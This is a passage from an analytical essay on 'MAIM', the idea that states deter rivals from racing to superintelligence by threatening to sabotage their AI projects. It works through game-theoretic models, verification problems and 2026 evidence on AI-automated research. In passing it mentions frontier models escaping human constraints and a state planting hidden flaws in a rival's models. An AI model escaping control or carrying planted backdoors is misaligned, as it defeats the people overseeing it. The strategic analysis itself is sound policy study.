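| China sabotages, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The third row is the dangerous one because, on Delaney's numbers, there is a 40% chance that the United States will press on even if China resorts to sabotage. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each raises it to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%.

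Delaney's 25% seems to be the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat, although he describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. He counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks cause a delay of that length, so by his definition the chance of the delay is at least 42%.

The calculation also leaves out the outcome that advocates of MAIM most want, in which fear of sabotage keeps the United States from racing and China never has to attack. Delaney acknowledges this possibility, remarking that if sabotage looked likely to succeed, the best American strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. But his premises describe China carrying out its threat and the United States then giving in, which is closer to compellence than to deterrence. The chance that the threat deters the United States without an attack would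 have to be added to his 25%.

Delaney doubts the second and third premises because China fears retaliation, there are no clear red lines, and the United States might ignore the threats or continue its work in hardened or dispersed data centres.

### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Delaney separates two conclusions that critics have often treated as one. The descriptive conclusion is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this about. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other, for example by expecting sabotage but wanting to prevent it, or by thinking it unlikely but wishing that China took the danger more seriously.

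Hendrycks and colleagues defend both conclusions but deny advocating attacks, comparing themselves to analysts who studied nuclear war without wanting one. The denial is fair but limited, since they do recommend that states improve their means of sabotage.

According to Delaney, the answer to the normative question depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American planner values a future under American dominance at 1, a shared future at 0.75, and both nuclear war and uncontrolled AI at 0. If a slowdown raises the chance of keeping control from 30% to 60%, a peaceful MAIM is worth 0.45 (60% of 0.75) and an unopposed American race is worth 0.30 (30% of 1). The planner should then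 prefer MAIM as long as its chance of ending in nuclear war is below one in three. If the slowdown raises the chance of control only to 40%, a peaceful MAIM is worth 0.30, the same as the race, so any risk of nuclear war makes MAIM the worse choice.

### Would superintelligence disempower a nuclear power?

The rest of Delaney's argument depends on the first premise. By "near-totally disempowered" he means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. The main argument for the premise is that a country that automates AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one, and then into military superiority.

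The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military part in another chapter of the RAND collection. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Advanced AI could undo that only if it made possible either a first strike that disarms a nuclear opponent or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

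A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. A real strike could survive some failures, but Fearon argues that even a brilliant AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success for such a complex, untested operation. Disabling an opponent's communications would not be enough either, because the effect would probably be temporary.

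The opponent would also respond, and could isolate its command systems more rigorously from outside networks and deploy decoys. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A perfect missile defence would be similarly difficult to achieve, because missiles can change course at random and there are other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences. These obstacles involve information, hardware and testing, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily overcome them.

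Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and American economic and conventional military superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon therefore sees little reason to think that a lead in AI would let one great power conquer another.

This is a strong argument against the fear of conquest, but it leaves two gaps in the case against the first premise. North Korea is safe from invasion but is not a great power. If American AI reduced China to a similar position, China would count as disempowered under Delaney's definition, and its leaders might take great risks to avoid that. Fearon also takes no position on AI systems that act against everyone's interests. Nuclear weapons might deter an American government that controls superintelligence, but they offer no obvious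 protection if the government loses control of it.

### Catching up instead

China might also escape disempowerment by staying close behind. Delaney points out that the size of the capability gap matters, not who reaches a threshold first. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing model weights, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach the threshold first because it expects to make better use of the technology. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, since it would damage work that China intended to copy.

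Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would break the pattern of small leads. If it sped up progress tenfold, as Hendrycks imagines, a rival that started its own recursion six months later would already be about five years of ordinary progress behind. China might close that gap by stealing the weights, but it has fewer chips to run them on.

A country with no hope of catching up has more reason to turn to sabotage. Delaney gives Russia as an example, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. This helps the case for MAIM, because a single frightened rival might be able to disable a project. It also means the most frightened government would decide when sabotage begins.

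### What Chinese leaders might believe

The premise could still hold even if Fearon is right about the technology, because it concerns what China expects. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast it is advancing or what it will actually do. A state might attack to stop a capability that was never possible, or ignore a real danger until it is too late.

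Some official Chinese statements in 2026 expressed alarm about AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival.

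Neither statement amounts to the first premise. Chen described a threat to computer networks. In the essay, the threat to human survival comes from AI that escapes control, not from American dominance, and the proposed remedy is international cooperation, beginning with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. It seems to him that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has also dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

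Governments don't publish their worst fears about a rival, so Chinese leaders may be more worried in private. But Delaney bases his 70% largely on an expectation that China's awareness will grow as AI advances, and the public record does not yet show that Chinese leaders hold the beliefs he expects.

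## Whether a threat of sabotage would be believed and obeyed

Even if Chinese leaders come to fear an American superintelligence as much as Delaney expects, they would still have to decide whether an attack was worth the risk. The United States would separately have to decide whether the prospect of an attack was a reason to stop, since a government can believe a threat and still ignore it.

### A game with three moves

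In a simple model, a racer has the leading AI project and a threatener fears that project. The racer moves first and either stops or continues. If it continues, the threatener either accepts this or strikes at the project. After a strike, the racer either accepts the damage or retaliates, which means war.

The numbers here are illustrative. If nobody interferes, the project has a 30% chance of letting the racer dominate the threatener, which would give the racer a payoff of 100 and the threatener a payoff of −100. A strike halves that chance. War lowers each side's payoff by a further 500.

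| How the game ends | Racer | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The racer stops | 0 | 0 |
| The racer continues, the threatener accepts | 30 | −30 |
| The threatener strikes, the racer absorbs the blow | 15 | −15 |
| The threatener strikes, the racer retaliates | −485 | −515 |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last move. After a strike, the racer gets 15 by absorbing the blow and −485 by retaliating, so it doesn't retaliate. Expecting this, the threatener strikes, because it gets −15 by striking and −30 by holding back. The racer expects the strike but continues anyway, because it still gets 15 by continuing and 0 by stopping. The threat is entirely credible but doesn't deter the racer, which would rather take the damage than give up. The one-shot game in which Root finds mutual sabotage has much the same outcome.

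In practice the threatener can't be sure that the racer won't retaliate. The racer's leaders might do so in anger or to discourage another attack, and a limited reprisal might escalate to war. If *w* is the probability that a strike leads to war, striking is worth −15 − 500*w* to the threatener. That is better than −30 only if *w* is below 3%.

Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike gives nearly the same answer. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π, where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the harm from a failed attack and π is the chance of disarming the enemy before it can retaliate. With a prize of 15, a harm of 500 and no cost of attacking, the chance of retaliation has to be below 2.9%.

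The ceiling depends heavily on how bad the threatener thinks domination would be compared with war. If it thinks domination would be as bad as war, at 500, the ceiling rises from 3% to 15%, and the intervention that Hendrycks and colleagues predict becomes much easier to believe. Only the risk of war that a strike adds counts, so a threatener that expects a war anyway has less to lose by striking.

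The racer also has trouble making its threats of retaliation believable. Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an attack on AI would probably put few of the attacker's troops at risk, so the victim would have to threaten the attacking country itself. Threatening only the attacker's AI projects might not deter a state that was losing the race, since it could be happy to lose its own projects in exchange for destroying the leader's more valuable ones. Harsher retaliation would do more damage, but the threat of it is harder to believe.

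Still, on these numbers the racer only has to convince the threatener that the chance of war is above 3%. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That possibility could affect Chinese planners' decision even if they thought a nuclear response unlikely.

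### How long a strike must delay the project

A strike on an AI project mostly delays it. Suppose that each month of delay lowers the chance of domination by 1.25 percentage points, so that a year's delay halves it. For the last column below, suppose also that a strike lowers the threatener's payoff by 3 even if there is no war, because it reveals a method of attack and may bring sanctions.

| Delay | Chance of domination | Highest acceptable risk of war | The same, if striking costs 3 |
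|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 6 months | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 months | 26.25% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| 1 month | 28.75% | 0.25% | Not worth striking |

With the added cost, a strike with no risk of war has to delay the project by about two and a half months to be worthwhile. A strike with a 1% risk of war has to delay it by more than six months, so one that only just met Delaney's six-month test would not be worthwhile for China.

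Delay helps the threatener only if the threatener uses the time, for example to catch up, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate. A six-month delay could let a state that is six months behind catch up, but it would make little difference to a state five years behind. Delay is probably most valuable just before an intelligence recursion.

The threatener could also strike again whenever the project recovered, but each strike would add to the risk of war. If each strike carried a 3% risk, five would carry a combined risk of 14%.

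A racer therefore has a reason to invest in recovering quickly. If its project could recover in three months instead of twelve, the highest risk of war that the threatener should accept would fall from 3% to 0.75%. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict over AI.

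### Why a racer might carry on regardless

A state might not obey a threat of sabotage even if the threatener were certain to strike. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make this objection in an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that halting AI development harms a state essentially as much as an attack would, because it loses the programme either way. David Abecassis makes a similar case in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. He thinks sabotage could probably only delay a project, and that a delay seems too small a loss to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake.

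Let *V* be what the racer expects to gain if nobody interferes, *q* the chance that a strike ends the project, and *e* any other harm the strike does to the racer. If continuing is certain to provoke a strike, continuing is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *e* and stopping is worth 0. When *e* is zero, continuing is better if *q* is less than 1, and the racer is indifferent if *q* is exactly 1. For example, if *V* is 30 and *q* is 0.9, continuing is still worth 3.

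Stopping is the better choice for the racer only if the additional harm, *e*, exceeds (1 − *q*)*V*. That threshold is 3 if the strike works 90% of the time and 15 if it works half the time. It rises if the racer doubts that the strike will come at all. If the racer thinks a strike has a 50% chance of coming and would work half the time, *e* has to exceed 45.

The threat may even encourage the racing state to hurry. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack.

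The objection is strong, but it assumes that stopping means losing everything. That would be true if the threatener demanded an end to advanced AI. MAIM's clearest red line is narrower and rules out only an intelligence recursion. A state that refrained from one could keep its data centres and engineers and go on selling ordinary AI, all of which it might lose in a missile attack if it went ahead. A narrower demand therefore leaves the racer with more to lose by defying it.

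The calculation also assumes that governments care only about average results. Abecassis accepts in the MIRI essay that cautious leaders might give up a project that was very likely to fail, even if the prize was large enough to justify the attempt on average. He also warns that fear or ambition could make leaders more reckless than usual.

Wildeford and Delaney note that giving in could also hurt the American government politically, since critics could portray it as weak and as yielding to blackmail if it negotiated under threat. Delaney suggests that the government could avoid this by attributing the slowdown to its own worries about safety.

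### Punishing the racer or rewarding it

In the original game, the racer would stop if a strike did more than 15 units of additional harm. The higher rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, which include threats to targets unrelated to AI, could involve that much harm. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, and that they would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

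A threat of punishment is also harder to believe than a threat of sabotage. When the time comes to act, the threatener has a selfish reason to wreck a project that endangers it. Once the project is in ruins, it gains nothing from hurting the racer further, and doing so increases the risk of war. It might still want to punish the racer to deter others, but that is a weaker motive. The threatener therefore faces a trade-off, because the racer could easily believe in a covert cyberattack but could also tolerate one, while a missile campaign would be much harder both to tolerate and to believe in.

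Rewarding the racer for stopping avoids this difficulty, and the best reward a rival can offer may be to stop as well. Suppose the rival making the threat has a project too. If both sides continue while sabotaging each other, each has a 15% chance of dominating the other. If only one continues, its chance is 30%. Domination is still worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser, and as long as anyone is racing, the danger of losing control of the technology lowers each side's payoff by 10.

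| What the two sides do | Racer | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Both press on under sabotage | −10 | −10 |
| Only the racer stops | −40 | 20 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |

If the threatener tells the racer to stop but intends to press on itself, the racer should refuse, because refusing yields −10 and obeying yields −40. If the threatener offers to stop as well, both sides gain by agreeing. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. He adds that China would likely provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead. *Against racing to AGI* counts a reciprocal slowdown of this kind among the advantages of mutual deterrence over a race.

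But once the racer has stopped, the threatener can get 20 by secretly starting again. The racer therefore needs a way to catch and punish cheating, such as the ability to sabotage the threatener's project. A state is less likely to obey a one-sided threat than a mutual one, even though the state making the threat would prefer it to be one-sided.

### Graduated disruption and the cost of hardening

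Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still help even if a rival were determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. Other states could begin with mild disruption to show that they were alarmed and willing to go further. They could tie their most serious threats to the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, which would give the rival a reason to choose safer ones. The rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project even if nobody attacked. And if it ignored demands for transparency and talks, other states would know it was hostile when deciding what to do next.

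Starting with mild attacks makes the threat more believable, because each small step carries little risk of war. The threat could also influence how a racer proceeds, even if it can't make the racer stop. In the formal version of the objection, the racer either continues or gives up, but a real racer could keep building better models while leaving humans in charge of the research. It might accept that limit to avoid the most serious attacks.

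The benefit of hardening is more doubtful. Suppose the racer can give up 5 to protect its project so well that a strike reduces the project's prospects by only a fifth, instead of a half. Continuing under attack is then worth 19 (24 minus 5), up from 15, so the racer hardens the project. But the threatener now gains only 6 by striking, and the highest risk of war it should accept falls from 3% to 1.2%. The protection also weakens every later threat, although the racer gives up the 5 only once.

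Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger when hardening takes a long time. If a racer pauses for two years to move its data centres underground, the threatener gains two years without attacking. If the racer keeps training in the open while it builds, the threatener may decide to strike before the shelter is ready, because its options will be worse afterwards. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic missiles alone, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

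The reply's last step, in which other states know the rival is hostile and consider what to do, does little to answer the objection. The racer can carry on unless those states would then go to war. If they would, it has a strong reason to stop, but the threat is now war instead of sabotage.

### Unreliable effects and unknown attackers

Wildeford and Delaney find sabotage far less dependable than nuclear retaliation. The victim of an attack could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and future projects might spread their computing across many sites or put it underground. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but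 did not stop it.

Some of this unreliability has not arisen yet. Delaney, writing alone, describes computing power as currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He adds that China could, without doing any physical damage, plant hidden flaws in American models or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use them for military work. Mazarr, however, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both can be right if a few strikes could temporarily halt the leading project but not cripple a whole industry.

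Uncertainty about the effects of sabotage weakens the threat. The threatener expects to gain less from a strike, so it has reason to accept less risk of war, and the racer has more hope of surviving an attack. A racer can exploit this uncertainty. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

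They also object that an AI-enabled attack could be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, which is right for sabotage meant only to make a project fail. Anonymity helps the saboteur, since a victim that doesn't know whom to blame is less likely to start a war. Mueller observes that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

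A saboteur that stays anonymous will find it harder to get obedience. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival can learn from early attacks alone that it has crossed a line, but a racer that mistakes the damage for a software fault won't learn this. If it suspects sabotage but can't tell whether China or Russia was responsible, it doesn't know whose demands to meet or who could promise to call off the attacks. It might also blame the wrong country. Private suspicion may be enough if there are few capable attackers. A saboteur could also admit responsibility through a confidential channel, but it would then give up some of the protection of secrecy.

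### Sparing the side that complies

As Schelling pointed out, compellence also needs a believable promise to spare a rival that complies. Suppose that a strike does 20 of additional harm, enough to make the racer stop if it is sure of being left alone afterwards. Continuing is then worth 15 − 20, or −5. If the racer thinks there is a chance *a* that the strike will come even after it stops, stopping is worth −20*a*. Once *a* is above 25%, the racer does better to continue, so the promise has to be fairly convincing. A more frightening strike helps only if the racer still believes that stopping will prevent it.

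A racer has several reasons to doubt that complying would protect it from sabotage. The tools that make the threat believable, such as hidden access to its computers, don't disappear when it complies. The threatener may suspect that the work has moved somewhere else, or may conclude from the racer's compliance that it can demand more. Mueller draws on the political scientist Reid Pauly's work on this "assurance dilemma" and concludes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. A rival that keeps its own project on hold, month by month, fits this description better than one that makes a single promise.

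Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If so, a racer has little reason to trust the threatener's word either, and will want to see for itself that the threatener is holding back. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI development, though he admits that there is too little trust for these promises to be enough by themselves. His pledge would be unconditional, so it would replace the threat of sabotage instead of adding a promise not to attack a state that complies.

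The racing state can also offer assurances instead of stopping. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. The main difficulty is that the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A penalty that looks large today could seem trivial next to what a dominant state would gain by breaking its promise, and the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or leave office. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

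Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, as it almost certainly would be. The 30% chance of domination in the game could be the product of three guesses: a 75% chance that AI can give a state such power, an 80% chance that the racer will get it, and a 50% chance that the racer would use it. If reassurance lowers the last guess to 20% and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of domination falls to 12%. A strike that halves that chance is then worth making only if the risk of war is below 1.2%, rather than 3%. The rival doesn't need to trust the racer completely, and it may be enough for the rival to think the promise will last until it can catch up.

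## What rivals can observe and where they draw the line

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival for racing, and promises to spare it otherwise, must be able to tell whether the rival is racing. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could. He gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025): chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress, breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, there are too many laboratories to watch, and the spying could itself start a conflict.

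### What outsiders can see

The MAIM proposal relies mainly on watching computing power, chips and data centres. These are hard to hide because a frontier data centre is enormous and gives off a lot of heat. But a satellite photograph shows how much computing a rival could do, not what it is using the machines for. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

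The opposite mistake is to miss a breakout that comes from better ideas instead of more hardware. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to follow algorithms, model architectures and efficient use of data as well. He gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers spent on their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. R1 didn't put China in the lead, so the surprise did the United States little harm, but a similar surprise during an intelligence recursion could do far more.

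Newer evidence supports Arnold on this point. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so a foreign analyst who only counted chips could easily have missed it.

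Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. He still thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American companies is lax and an authoritarian state can watch its own people more closely. Chinese developers release many models openly, but American analysts can learn only about finished models this way, not the ones in training. The imbalance is a problem for mutual restraint, since a government that sees little of its rival's work has more reason to assume the worst.

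Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can find out how close a project is to superintelligence can often steal its methods too. Even evidence shared to reassure a rival may be detailed enough to help it catch up. Anthropic faced a milder form of this problem with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

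Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, not specifically of MAIM. They are right that spies would misread data centres even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But MAIM is supposed to be more stable than an unmanaged race, and it can't be more stable if governments act on bad information.

### How many alarms would be real

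Even good spies would raise mostly false alarms if real breakouts were rare. Suppose 5% of projects are real breakouts, spies catch 80% of those, and they also raise alarms about 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would catch 40 of the 50 real breakouts and raise false alarms about 95 of the 950 harmless projects. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be real.

Catching every breakout would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. If a government waited for two independent alarms before acting, 77% of its warnings would be real, but it would miss 36% of breakouts instead of 20%. Independent evidence may also be hard to get, since a satellite photograph and an intercepted chip order could mislead for the same reason. These results depend heavily on the guess that 5% of projects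 are breakouts. If 20% were, two-thirds of single alarms would be real at the original error rates.

Missed alarms and false alarms both make the racer harder to deter. In the earlier three-move game, the racer stopped if a strike would do more than 15 units of additional harm, provided that a strike was certain if it continued and impossible if it stopped. Suppose instead that the threatener strikes whenever it gets an alarm, and that the chance of an alarm is 80% if the racer continues and 10% if it stops. If *e* is the additional harm, continuing is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (15 − *e*), or 18 − 0.8*e*, and stopping is worth −0.1*e*. The racer now stops only if the additional harm exceeds about 26 units.

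The threatener also has less reason to strike. If only 30% of alarms are real and hitting a harmless project achieves nothing, the average gain from a strike falls from 15 to about 4.4, and the highest risk of war the threatener should accept falls from 3% to 0.9%. A government would often do nothing if it knew its error rate, but might start a war over a false alarm if it didn't.

### What a red line has to do

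In the MIRI essay, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat and its target: the threatener must be believably able and willing to act, the threatened harm must outweigh the gain from defiance, and the target must respond to incentives. The other three concern the red line. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the threatener must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main weakness.

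He illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do, but the implicit line is a large-scale attack on the island, which everyone would notice.

An intelligence recursion, MAIM's clearest red line, is harder to see. Hendrycks expects it to take months and to be visible and open to sabotage. Abecassis objects that a rival who waited for the recursion would be reacting about as late as it could. States would presumably tolerate AI that writes software by itself, but that might be only a short step from an AI-designed cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. If that step took days or weeks, a rival might not have time to detect it, agree on what it meant and attack.

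Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. Delaney also thinks China would probably have time to notice, and that a sudden jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. These are forecasts of something that has never happened, and if they are wrong, the state making the threat will find out too late to act.

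States could leave more time by drawing the line earlier and forbidding models capable of running a recursion, whether or not anyone uses them for it. But Abecassis points out that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, that developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and that they can make it considerably more capable after training. He prefers to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which rivals can monitor.

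A limit on hardware would make violations easier to see, but it would also rule out much harmless AI, which would leave a racer with less to lose by defying the threat. If better algorithms can substitute for hardware, as Arnold argues, the limit would have to keep getting tighter.

Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the threatener can't monitor without inspections. The threatener might avoid this problem by making the refusal of inspections the red line, since a refusal is easy to see. But it would then be threatening to attack a rival that might only be protecting trade secrets, and that threat is hard to believe.

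### Salami tactics

A state uses salami tactics when it advances in steps, each too small to provoke a response. Abecassis and Delaney both expect these tactics to be a problem for MAIM. In Delaney's version, the United States slowly adds computing capacity and lengthens its training runs, and China never sees a clear break that would prompt it to intervene.

Suppose a racer raises its chance of dominating its rival from zero to 30% in thirty equal steps. With the payoffs used earlier, preventing all thirty would be worth 30 to the threatener and would justify a risk of war of up to 6%. Preventing only the next step would be worth 1, which would justify a risk of up to 0.2%. A threatener that judged each step by itself would therefore probably never strike. A more far-sighted one would consider where the steps were leading, but the loss from waiting for one more would always look small, and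 whichever step it finally chose to strike at would seem arbitrary to everyone else.

### Testing the recursion line in 2026

AI research has so far been automated step by step. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

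This is not yet a recursion, since the research is not fully autonomous, but it is unclear which figure between 26% and 100% should alarm Beijing. If the share rose evenly, it grew by about four percentage points a month, and no single month would have looked like the start of something new. Other measures moved at different speeds. In an internal test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

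A line based on research speed would be no clearer. In August, Anthropic's public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less sure and called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. Its own estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate.

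METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early-warning threshold, which it considered the models to have plausibly crossed already. METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even though it had seen unpublished data and interviewed staff. A foreign intelligence service that stole the same files might not be able to tell whether the threshold had been crossed either.

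A line drawn at full automation of AI research could also come too late. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. By October, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. If a developer doubled its pace for a year while its rival's stayed the same, its lead would grow by a year of ordinary progress, even without recursion. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so the true gain may be smaller, but Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

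Much AI development happens out of public view. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) about unreleased models far more powerful than the ones the two companies sell. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If that happened, rivals could no longer follow progress through product launches. They already miss a good deal, because a model can be helping to build its successor before the public has heard of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

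Anthropic's August risk report includes one such model, "Model 2", which the company meant to keep for internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, compares two of its results. On a general index of capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5 model. A spy could report either a minor upgrade or progress toward recursive self-improvement, depending on which result they obtained.

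Still, these models are less secret than a hidden weapons laboratory. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 itself, insiders talked to a reporter, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Chinese leaders can know that stronger models exist without knowing exactly what they can do. American leaders would probably learn less about a similar model in China.

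A gradual and partly hidden change could still lead a government to carry out a threat. But the government would probably act when something frightened its leaders, such as a leaked test score or a spectacular result, rather than when research became fully autonomous. A racer would then find it hard to stay safe by stopping just short of full autonomy.

### Whether an ambiguous line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines fixed in advance. The United States threatens a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, yet no cyberattack has taken down the country's power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also constrain them without listing every forbidden act. Delaney adds that it is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably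 be bolder if it knew it could intrude with impunity.

Vagueness can deter, and a calculation shows when. Suppose that a racer can take ten steps and that one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, will provoke a strike. The first step carries a 10% risk, and if five steps pass without a response, the sixth carries a 20% risk. A racer willing to accept a risk of 8% per step would not even start. But suppose the racer thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is a bluff. The first step then carries a 5% risk, and because each unanswered step makes a bluff more likely, the risk rises only to 6.7% by the sixth. The same racer would take eight steps before stopping. An ambiguous line can therefore deter well if the racer is sure that a line exists, but much less well if it has doubts.

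The examples also differ from AI because everyone notices a blackout and radar can track a jet, so only the victim's response is ambiguous. With a recursion, the two sides may also disagree about whether it has happened. In law, courts decide what is reasonable, and their past decisions guide later ones, but no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China. The power grid may also have survived for reasons other than deterrence, for instance because no capable state had enough to gain from attacking it.

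Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They expect continuing talks to clarify how each side would respond to specific developments, and they propose limited sabotage as a warning if talks fail. Such warnings depend on accurate alarms. If only 30% of alarms are real, 70% of the warnings would hit a state that had done nothing wrong, and that state would learn nothing about where the line was.

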